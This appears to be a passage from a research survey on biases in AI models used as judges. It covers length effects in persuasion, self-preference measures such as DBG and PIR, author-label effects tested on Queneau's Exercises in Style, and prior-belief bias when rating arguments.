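Length probably often helps persuasive text. On ChangeMyView, longer replies succeeded more often with both people and models. The AI models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues also lost their advantage over practised debaters when they had to write shorter, slower messages. But those limits also left less room for facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra words would have helped without the extra facts.

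Whether a judge should reward persuasiveness also depends on its task. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the promoted answer.

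| Answer the persuader promoted | Chose it with Claude | Chose it with a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Some quiz takers would have chosen the promoted answer anyway, so the gaps between the columns are more informative than the percentages. Claude's advantage was about three times as large when it was promoting a wrong answer. A judge asked to predict which messages will work should reward whatever gave Claude this advantage, including length if that contributed. It should be much more cautious about rewarding those qualities when asked which case is better argued, because they may have led people to wrong answers.

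Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded more people because it expressed more conviction. But they did not randomly assign how long or how confident the messages were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of tone or content.

### An experiment to separate words from content

To separate them, a researcher could write each argument in four versions, with two or four reasons and with 200 or 400 words, and give the same versions to people and to a judge. With a control group for comparison, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

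| Version | Rise in people's support | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two reasons, 200 words | 2.0 points | 5.0 |
| Two reasons, 400 words | 2.5 points | 6.5 |
| Four reasons, 200 words | 4.0 points | 6.0 |
| Four reasons, 400 words | 4.5 points | 7.5 |

People add 0.5 points for 200 extra words and 2 points for two extra reasons, so they give the words a quarter as much weight as the reasons. The judge adds 1.5 points for the words and 1 point for the reasons, which gives the words one and a half times as much weight. This judge has a length bias, and the right correction would cut its reward for 200 extra words from 1.5 points to 0.25 and keep its reward for the reasons the same.

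Most texts in ordinary collections of arguments are like the first and last rows, because people with more reasons write more. A regression on those rows would attribute the judge's whole 2.5-point difference to length and remove it, even though the longer version raised support by 2.5 points more. The two middle rows make it possible to separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of reasons.

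The experiment would be expensive. The margin of error in Hackenburg and colleagues' large study was about three times the effect of the extra words in this example. Reducing that margin to half a point would take roughly nine times as many people. Ratings would be cheaper to collect and would be enough for a judge meant only to predict ratings.

An editor could cut each story to half its length while keeping every event, and each reader could rate only one of the two versions. If readers preferred the full versions by about as much as the judge did, the judge's preference would not be a bias.

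## Experiments on whether judges favour their own text

A model judge may prefer its own story to a rival's because the story is better, because the judge wrote it, or because it has a familiar machine style. Only the second reason is self-preference. When researchers controlled for quality and for the judge's general mistakes, most of the apparent self-preference disappeared, though several of the stronger judges still favoured their own weaker answers. Nobody has run an equally careful test on stories.

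### What a win rate leaves out

Zheng and colleagues named the effect "self-enhancement bias" in 2023, but they had too little data to tell whether their judges showed it. An obvious measure is the judge's win rate for itself, the share of pairs in which it picks its own text. Suppose a judge picks its own story in 70 of 100 pairs. If readers also prefer those stories in 70 pairs, quality explains the result. If readers split evenly, the judge is favouring something other than quality, but its win rate can't show what. A researcher could replace the judge's stories with equally good ones by another model. If the judge still picked the replacements in 70 pairs, the result would not depend on the judge having written the stories.

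*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to account for differences in quality. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but those answers were often better. Judges were most likely to choose their own wrong answer over a right one on questions they had answered badly themselves.

### Subtracting a reference score

For open-ended writing, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took the majority verdict of three other models as a reference. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the difference between the possibly biased judge and this "gold" judge:

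DBG = (judge's win rate for its own text) − (reference win rate for the same text)

If a judge picks its own story in 70% of pairs and the reference picks that judge's story in 60%, the judge's DBG score is 10 points. If the reference picked it in 75%, the score would be −5, and the judge would underrate its own stories even though it still picked them in 70% of pairs.

The score rests on the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's text and its rival's, and b the bonus that the judge gives its own text. Then

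DBG = average of [ logistic(δ + b) − logistic(δ) ]

and with no bonus the two terms cancel.

In one test, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judged their own answers against the other's on 500 chatbot instructions. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, and Llama picked its own 50.0% of the time. The reference judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time and Llama's 45.5%. A model's DBG score is the rate at which it picks its own answers minus the rate at which the reference judges pick them, so Qwen scores −2.2 and Llama +4.5. Without the reference judges, Qwen would seem to favour itself slightly, because it picked its own answers more often than Llama picked them.

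Two judges can have the same DBG score but different bonuses, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Llama-3.1-70B gave itself 12.4% of wins against QwQ-32B, a much better model, while the reference gave it 7.6%. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 gave itself 53.8% against Llama, while the reference gave it 49.0%. Both DBG scores are 4.8 points. But if every pair in a comparison had the same quality gap, the bonus b would be 0.54 for Llama and 0.19 for the DeepSeek model.

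Unreliable judging also raises the DBG score of a weak model. If a model's answers deserve to win 10% of the time but it chooses winners at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and score 40 without any self-preference. Chen and colleagues report a score of 41.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. They recommend larger judges as less biased, but the smaller model may have been choosing at random.

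The reference can be wrong too. Chen and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 100 pairs of answers by a large and a small Llama model. The annotators preferred the large model's answer in 63% of pairs and the reference favoured it in 66%, but the two agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, a kappa of about 0.43. Because the reference differed from the annotators by 3 points overall, it can't confirm a DBG score of 2 or 3.

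### Comparing texts of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality differences before comparing answers. Twenty models answered 100 chatbot instructions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart.

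Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones by the others, in both orders. The share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times is its PIR, or "probabilistic inclination ratio". For a baseline, called Null-PIR, the judge compared equal answers by two other models. The researchers designated one of the two as the target and counted how often the judge picked it both times. The bias is the difference:

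bias = PIR − Null-PIR

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Its bias of 0.307 was the largest of the 20 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229. To check the models' competence, the researchers had them compare answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models chose the higher-scoring answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own text by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' text by more than 0.08, and three fell between.

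Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. By their definition, each pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target. One of these entries counts if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and neither counts if its choice changes with the order. The baseline is therefore half the judge's consistency rate, whatever length or style the judge prefers.

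A judge that always picks the longer answer, whoever wrote it, can appear to favour its own text. It never flips, so its baseline is 0.5. If its own answers are longer in 80% of pairs, its PIR is 0.8 and its measured bias is 0.3, close to LongCat's 0.307. Similarly, Claude's negative result might mean that its answers lacked something it rewards in any text. Researchers could check by giving the same pairs to other judges. If those judges picked LongCat's answers nearly as often as LongCat did, little of LongCat's measured bias would be self-preference.

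The equal-quality label is also uncertain. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the gap the study allowed between "equal" answers. Three experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, although Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

### Self-recognition and familiarity

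*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The experiments used news summaries written by people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 could tell its own summary from one by another model or a person 73.5% of the time. It also preferred its own summaries far more strongly than human raters did. The raters chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%.

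To test whether recognising their own text causes models to prefer it, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on 500 examples, both were more than 90% accurate. Across the trained versions, preference for a model's own summaries rose nearly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing summaries by length or number of vowels, showed the same relationship.

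Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove their explanation. Alternatively, the training may have carried over from one question to the other. It rewarded the model for answering with the position of its own summary, and the question about quality also asked for a position, so the model might keep giving the answer it had learned. Training the model to count vowels doesn't rule this out, because that training never rewarded it for picking its own text.

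Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that what matters is familiarity, whoever wrote the text. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens (words or pieces of words) the probability pᵢ, based on the prompt and everything before that token, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ )

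Perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth. A story that begins "Once upon a time" starts with low perplexity, but an unusual word in every line would make its overall perplexity high. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability.

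Wataoka and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena and judge models from the same period. Most of the judges they could test preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than the human voters. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. This supports the idea that judges favour their own text because it is familiar, rather than because they wrote it, and it might explain why Llama gave near-perfect scores to stories by other models. But people also tended to prefer low-perplexity answers, which may have been clearer, and the study didn't vary perplexity while keeping the content the same.

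Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers define the bias as the difference between these rates, which is 0.520 for GPT-4.

A judge that always picked the better answer could produce most of that difference. Suppose a model's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs and voters recognise the better answer 90% of the time. They will vote for the model's answer in 82 pairs, correctly in 81, and for the rival's answer in 18, correctly in 9. The judge would therefore agree with 81 of the 82 votes for the model and 9 of the 18 votes against it, a difference of 0.49 in agreement rates. GPT-4's answers had won 88% of the votes, so its bias may have been much smaller than 0.520.

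### The sceptical test

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies mistake confusion for self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may also struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it will sometimes choose its own by accident.

Their control replaces the judge's answer with another model's. They start with cases in which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they find a third model whose answer is also worse than that rival's, put it in place of the judge's own, and ask again. If the judge favours its own text, its own inferior answer should get more votes than the replacement. They applied the control to 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies. These results show how much the outcome varied, with the third column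 calculated from the published figures:

| Judge and task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for another model's | Surplus for its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chatbot instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chatbot instructions | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chatbot instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, exam questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
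| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The tiny Qwen model chose at random regardless of who had written the answer, as might be expected from its large DBG score. The 14-billion-parameter version, with a DBG score near zero, gave its own inferior answers 9.2 points more than other models' inferior answers. So larger judges may have more self-preference, at least among the Qwen models, which would contradict the advice to choose them because they have less. Larger judges make fewer mistakes, though, so they may still be the better choice.

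On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured exceeded the control, and about half of the tests remained statistically significant. Individual results varied widely, and negative ones such as GPT-4's offset positive ones such as Llama-3.3-70B's in the average. GPT-4's result also conflicts with what Panickssery and colleagues found on the same kind of summaries, but it used GPT-5's opinion as the reference and is based on only 104 cases.

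A judge might favour its own wrong answer because it would choose that option again, no matter who argued for it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by limiting the replacements to those that gave the same wrong answer, and the results were similar, though less precise. A shared conclusion therefore doesn't explain the surplus. Familiarity might still explain it, since the judge will usually find another model's text less predictable than its own. To test this, researchers would need replacements that matched the judge's own answers in both perplexity and quality.

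### When readers disagree about quality

All three measures need somebody to say how good the texts are, and with stories that choice can determine the result. Suppose that a judge picks its own stories over human-written ones in 80% of pairs. Its DBG score depends on who supplies the reference (these numbers are invented):

| Reference | Prefers the judge's stories | DBG score |
|---|---|---|
| Three other models | 78% | 2 |
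| Lay readers | 60% | 20 |
| Experts | 25% | 55 |

Ismayilzada and colleagues found differences in the same direction when models, lay readers and experts rated short stories. This judge would look nearly unbiased if compared with other models, because they share its preference for machine text. If it were compared with experts, every disagreement would count as self-preference, even when the judge only shares the taste of ordinary readers.

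The equal-quality method fails if, for example, the scoring models undervalue spare prose, because some pairs they score as equal will then contain an excellent spare story and a mediocre ornate one. A judge that writes spare prose and picks its own story from such a pair will look biased, even though many readers would agree with its choice. Roytburg and colleagues' control is less sensitive to such errors, because a mistaken reference may misclassify the judge's stories and the replacements equally often. It still fails if the reference undervalues something particular to the judge's style, because some of the judge's stories labelled inferior will then be good.

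An experiment can do without a reference if two judges rate each other's stories as well as their own. Suppose that judge A gives its own stories an average of 4.5 and judge B's stories 4.3, while judge B gives A's stories 4.0 and its own 4.4. If A's stories were better, both judges should rate them higher. Instead, A rates its own 0.2 higher and B rates its own 0.4 higher. Quality that both judges recognise can't explain the combined 0.6, but the ratings can't show how much of it comes from each judge. The judges might also have different tastes and write to suit them, in which case each would prefer its own stories, but not because it wrote them.

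### Evidence from stories and short creative answers

Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both favoured their own stories. They took 997 stories by people, each four to six sentences long and built around three given words. Each model wrote 1,071 stories to nearly the same instructions. The study compared these sets of ratings:

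| Rater | Human stories | GPT-3.5 stories | Claude stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | No | Yes |

The study lacks the ratings needed to explain its result. No people rated the model stories, so human readers might have preferred them too, as lay readers did in Ismayilzada and colleagues' similar study. Neither model rated the other's stories, so GPT-3.5 might have liked Claude's as much as its own. The finding fits all three explanations equally well. Collecting the missing ratings would take about 2,000 more from the models, which would be cheap, and a sample from people.

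*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2025) found no self-preference with much shorter texts. It used a standard creativity test that asks for new uses for a common object. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash suggested 300 uses for five objects, including a fork and a cotton swab, and then scored and ranked the whole collection. The models gave similar scores to their own and each other's suggestions. The rank correlation between judges averaged above 0.7, and their correlation with an "oracle" that sorted the suggestions into three levels of creativity averaged above 0.77.

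Each suggestion's oracle level depended on the prompt that had produced it, not on a human rating. The lowest level came from a request for common uses, and the highest from a long prompt followed by complaints such as "Really? Is this the best you can do?" Agreement with the oracle therefore shows that the judges could distinguish an ordinary use from one produced by an elaborate prompt, which is fairly easy.

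High correlations are also weak evidence against self-preference in this design. Al Rabeyah and colleagues averaged the scores for each model's five suggestions at each level, which gave 12 averages to rank for each object. Two judges that put the three levels in the correct order would have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.79 on those 12, even if each always ranked its own suggestions first within a level. The similar scores for own and other suggestions are better evidence, but the prompts asked for five words and no adjectives, which left almost no room for a distinctive style. It is still unknown whether these judges favour their own text when it is long enough to have one.

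The results from Yang and colleagues can't reliably show whether creative work makes the bias stronger. Their 100 instructions included 36 text-generation tasks that could have tested this, but their two sets of results for these tasks disagree. For example, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's bias is 0.86 in one set and 0.336 in the other.

### Hiding who wrote the text

If a judge favours text that it recognises, disguising the text should help. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with questions about long passages, many of them fiction. They looked at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and a rival's was right, and had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality. For four of the judges, the results were:

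| Judge | Chose the right answer, before | After | Identified its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The improvement is real but small, and three of the judges still chose the right answer much less often than they would have by chance. The figures also give reason to doubt that self-recognition is the main cause. Mistral-Small correctly identified its own answer only 8% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73% of these cases. The synonyms improved its judgment by almost 7 points, while its recognition score fell by only about 1 point.

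Small changes can also make a judge less accurate when its own answer is right. Across all cases with one right answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges that Mahbub and Feng tested, by up to 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge reworded the rival's answer in its own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. The rewording might also have weakened the rival's argument, because the judge was restating correct reasoning about a passage it had misunderstood.

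Chen and colleagues had more success when a third model rewrote both answers. When it rewrote them in an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Some of the smaller model's drop may reflect better judging rather than less self-preference, because the DBG score doesn't separate the two.

Methods that reword text before a model judges it suit factual answers much better than fiction. An explanation of why a character left home loses little when a model rewords it. But replacing even two words with synonyms can spoil a rhyme or a joke. A story or poem rewritten by another model is a different piece of work, so the judge's verdict on it may not apply to the original.

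### Changing the questions or the judge

Another approach splits the judgment into separate criteria and leaves the text unchanged. Yang and colleagues asked four biased judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. Measured bias fell by 31.5% on average. Much of this came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the average fall for the other three was less than a fifth. Their measure can't distinguish self-preference from a preference for length or style, so the method may have reduced either. It would also need new criteria for fiction, where accuracy and clarity are often irrelevant.

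Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has had mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference rose in Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation sometimes slightly raised their measure of self-preference.

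The simplest remedy is to use a judge that wrote none of the texts, as Mahbub and Feng recommend. Roytburg and colleagues' results roughly suggest that this would help a lot if it replaced a judge like Llama-3.3-70B, which had a 23-point surplus, and not at all if it replaced one that guesses. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving a whole family of models for judging, because a judge may also favour text by other models in its family. It warns that the bias may persist even then, since different families are trained on much of the same text. Yang and colleagues say that their results don't separate self-preference from a preference for the judge's family, so the additional benefit of changing families is unknown.

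A Gemini judge comparing GPT and Claude stories would have no text of its own to favour, but it might still prefer whichever style is closer to Gemini's. When the comparison is between human and machine stories, using a judge from a different model family won't help if that judge also prefers machine text in general.

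## Experiments that change the author label or the claim

If a researcher changes only the author label on a story, any shift in the verdict comes from the label or from chance. In such experiments, model judges marked text down when it was labeled as machine-written, and they did so more strongly than people. Model judges of arguments also gave much higher marks to claims they accepted, even when the text offered no support for them.

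### A bus journey in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same anecdote 99 times. A man on a crowded bus quarrels with another passenger, and two hours later a friend tells him that his overcoat needs an extra button. One version is in Cockney, another is a sonnet, and another avoids the letter "e". For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. They produced a machine version of each by giving GPT-4 Queneau's plainest telling and a one-line instruction, such as to rewrite it as a haiku.

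The judges saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the named style. They were 556 people, who each compared five pairs, and 13 models, which compared every pair three times in each condition. In the blind condition nothing indicated who had written either version. In the second condition true labels named Queneau and GPT-4, and in the third the labels were the wrong way round. Each person saw only one condition. The judges chose GPT-4's version this often:

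| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin define the bias as the reversed figure minus the true one:

models: 64.1 − 29.8 = 34.3 points

people: 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 points

The texts are the same in both conditions, so a judge that ignored the labels would have a bias of about zero, whichever versions it preferred. The models picked the text labeled as human-written in 67% of comparisons, and people did so in 57%. These shares equal 50% plus half of the bias. Each of the 13 models had a larger bias than people did on average.

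The label mattered most when the two versions were close, which is also when position matters most. In seven of the styles, the models chose GPT-4's version between 40% and 60% of the time when they couldn't see the labels, and the average bias was 52 points. In seven others, they chose it less than 20% of the time without labels, and the average bias was 10 points.

Labels could affect even a judgment about a simple rule. GPT-4's attempt to avoid the letter "e" contains nine of them, while Wright's has none. The models still chose GPT-4's version 64% of the time when it carried Queneau's name, compared with 29% when it was labeled correctly. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often under Queneau's name, 18% of the time compared with 39%, but only about 30 people judged this pair in each condition, so the difference could be chance.

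The models' explanations also changed with the labels. Wright's Cockney relies on heavy phonetic spelling. Models praised this as a commitment to the accent when the label was true and criticised it as caricature when the label said AI. Haverals and Martin conclude that the label works by reversing the models' criteria. But the prompt told the models to give their verdict before their explanation, so the explanations may be justifications for a choice that the label had already influenced in some other way.

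### Plainer labels and more writers

The original labels differed in more than the kind of author. One named a celebrated writer and the other a product, and one text was "written" while the other was "generated". Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with two other sets of labels:

| Labels | GPT-4's version chosen, true labels | Reversed labels | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, naming Queneau and GPT-4 | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
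| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| "A human" and "an award-winning AI" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |

The researchers call the effects comparable in size, but the neutral labels reduced the bias by a third. Queneau's name, or the contrast between writing and generating, probably accounts for that third. The rest seems to be a response to the categories of human and machine. This remaining bias was about the same size (23.8 points) when the researchers set the temperature to 0, so randomness in the models' output doesn't explain it. People never saw the neutral labels, so the claim that models are 2.5 times as biased as people applies only to labels that name Queneau.

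A second study checked whether the result depended on GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models, including GPT-4, each wrote all 30 exercises and then judged every model's versions against the human ones, giving 17,596 verdicts. The models chose the machine version 54.5% of the time when blind, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels, a bias of 25.8 points in favour of the human label. Cohere's Command R was the most biased judge, averaging 54.8 points. Some combinations of judge and writer showed a bias in favour of the AI label, but of at most 6.7 points, or two pairs out of 30.

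Both studies used models available by mid-2025 and compared the machines with one author, Queneau, in one translation. A different experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to him.

### Labels on children's stories

Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, had ChatGPT write three Italian stories in the manner of Roald Dahl. Four models then rated each story on its own, with a label that credited it to a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each filled in a questionnaire 100 times for every story and label, which made 3,600 questionnaires. These are some of the average scores:

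| Question | Human | Human and AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1–7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1–7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could win a literary prize (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1–5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

Text scored higher on every question about quality when it was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written. A label crediting both a human and an AI closed most of the gap in beauty and excitement, but only about half of the gap on the prize question.

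The beauty question is a better test of bias than the prize question. A jury might well turn down a story by an AI, so a judge that lowers its estimate of the story's chances may be right, but the same sentences should be equally beautiful whoever wrote them. The labels had little effect on answers to yes-or-no questions about the content, such as whether the story included violence. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that these questions leave less room for subjective judgment.

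The 3,600 questionnaires cover only three stories, so they measure precisely how four models responded to those stories but only roughly how models respond to stories in general. Every condition had a label, so the study can't separate a penalty for AI authorship from a bonus for human authorship. In Haverals and Martin's first study, where both labels always appeared together, GPT-4's versions lost 20 points when true labels were added and gained 15 when false ones were added.

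### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

An author label can also present work as the judge's own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this on ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove any trace of a writer's style, they had the models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how well the parts depended on one another, and how worth telling the story would be.

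Without labels, the judges showed no general self-preference once the researchers accounted for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. For each judge, the researchers then made 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and some selections appeared in more than one pair. The judge rated each selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model".

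| Actual source | "Your own" label | "Another language model" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the author label shifted the average score by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. When judges were told that another model's selection was their own, they rated it as highly as one they had actually made.

Chae and colleagues also compared the labelled scores with the same judges' earlier blind scores, and the judges differed in how they responded:

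| Judge | Change under "your own" | Change under "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Average of all ten | +0.15 | −0.28 |

About two thirds of the average effect came from lower scores under the second label. Chae and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for others' work. But only that label mentions a language model, so the judges may have been marking down machine work, as they did with Queneau. A third label, such as "a human's selection", would help to separate these explanations. If judges gave higher scores under it than under the second label, the penalty would be for machines. The rise under "your own", which eight of the ten judges showed, is harder to explain as a bias against machines.

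The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "your own" label slightly raised the overall score (by 0.20 on a ten-point scale) and the novelty score (by 0.24), but slightly lowered the feasibility score (by 0.12).

### Favouring machine text and marking it down

Judges' preference for machine-written text is compatible with their penalty for an AI label, because a judge can favour a text's wording and still mark it down when told that an AI wrote it. In Haverals and Martin's first study, the models chose GPT-4's science-fiction version 79% of the time without author labels, 46% with true labels, and 85% with reversed labels.

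The Bradley–Terry formula shows how the two tendencies combine. Let δ be the judge's preference for the machine's text when blind, and let b be the bonus that it gives to whichever text has the human label. The probability that it picks the machine's text is then

no labels: logistic(δ)

true labels: logistic(δ − b)

reversed labels: logistic(δ + b)

For the 13 models together, the figures with true and reversed labels imply that b is about 0.72. Suppose a judge has this label bias and a preference for machine prose of δ = 1. It will pick the machine's text 73% of the time when blind and 85% of the time with reversed labels. With true labels it marks the machine's text down, but still picks it 57% of the time.

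If readers were evenly split between the texts, the judge would be closer to them with labels (57% for the machine's text) than without (73%), because the label penalty would cancel part of its preference for machine style. The improvement would be a coincidence, since a judge with the same label bias but no style preference (δ = 0) would pick the machine's text only 33% of the time.

### Why the blind judges seemed neutral

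The models averaged 49.4% in the blind condition, whereas Llama gave model-written stories higher scores on all 11 qualities in the study by Tutone and colleagues. But the 49.4% combines large preferences in both directions, so it doesn't show that the models were neutral. They never chose GPT-4's version of "Hesitation", in which the narrator keeps faltering, but they chose its "Logical analysis" 95% of the time. A different set of 30 exercises could easily have given an average well above or below 50%.

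The human writers were also very different. Queneau was a master of this kind of exercise and Wright's translation was impressive in its own right, while Tutone and colleagues used stories by members of a Reddit forum. A judge with the same preference for machine prose would choose it less often when the human writing was better. The machine writers differed too. Haverals and Martin used GPT-4, which was already old when they ran their experiment, while the forum stories competed with models such as GPT-5.2. When 14 models wrote the exercises, the blind share rose to 54.5%.

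The two studies also asked their judges different questions. Haverals and Martin asked which text matched a style, so a well-written text in the wrong style should have lost. Tutone and colleagues asked for separate scores for qualities such as creativity and fluency, so general polish had more chance to affect the result. And they used a single judge, which may not score texts the way the other models would.

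The judges in the blind condition may also have recognised Wright's translation. The prompt named Queneau and his story in every condition, and the models' training data may have included this well-known translation. A judge that recognised it might have favoured it without any label. Recognition would also make a false label less believable, in which case the actual label bias could be larger than 34 points.

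None of these explanations is clearly better supported than the others. A researcher could easily test several of them by asking the same judges to compare Tutone and colleagues' stories in pairs and to score the exercises one at a time. If the preference for machine text depended on the scoring method rather than the set of texts, the choice of human authors would matter less.

### Hiding the author

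The obvious remedy for attribution bias is blinding, which means removing everything that shows who wrote the text, including bylines, notices of AI use, and system names in headings or file names. Some programs have a model grade and improve its own draft, and Chae and colleagues warn that telling the model the draft is its own may distort the grade. Such a program could present the draft unsigned.

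If the author label can't be removed, a developer can show the judge each text once under each label and average the scores, as with the two orders in a pairwise comparison. The difference between the two scores measures that judge's label bias for that kind of text. This is worth measuring each time because judges differ. In Haverals and Martin's second study, Command R's average bias was more than twice that of the judges as a group.

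Blinding removes only the author label. A judge may still recognise a machine's style, and any preference for that style remains. Blinding also can't remove the influence of a judge's beliefs about an argument's claim, because the judge has to read the claim.

### Rating an argument by its claim

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. Their collection, ConvinceQA, has 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful claims such as stereotypes. The arguments are matched across opposing sides and range from a bare statement of the claim to a developed case for it.

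One pair of bare statements differs by a single word:

| Statement | Model's score | Human raters' score |
|---|---|---|
| "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19." | 1 | 1 |
| "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19." | 6 | 1 |

Neither sentence gives a reason, so the human raters gave both the lowest score. The model explained its score of 6 by citing the second sentence's reliance on evidence and scientific consensus, although that sentence contains no evidence.

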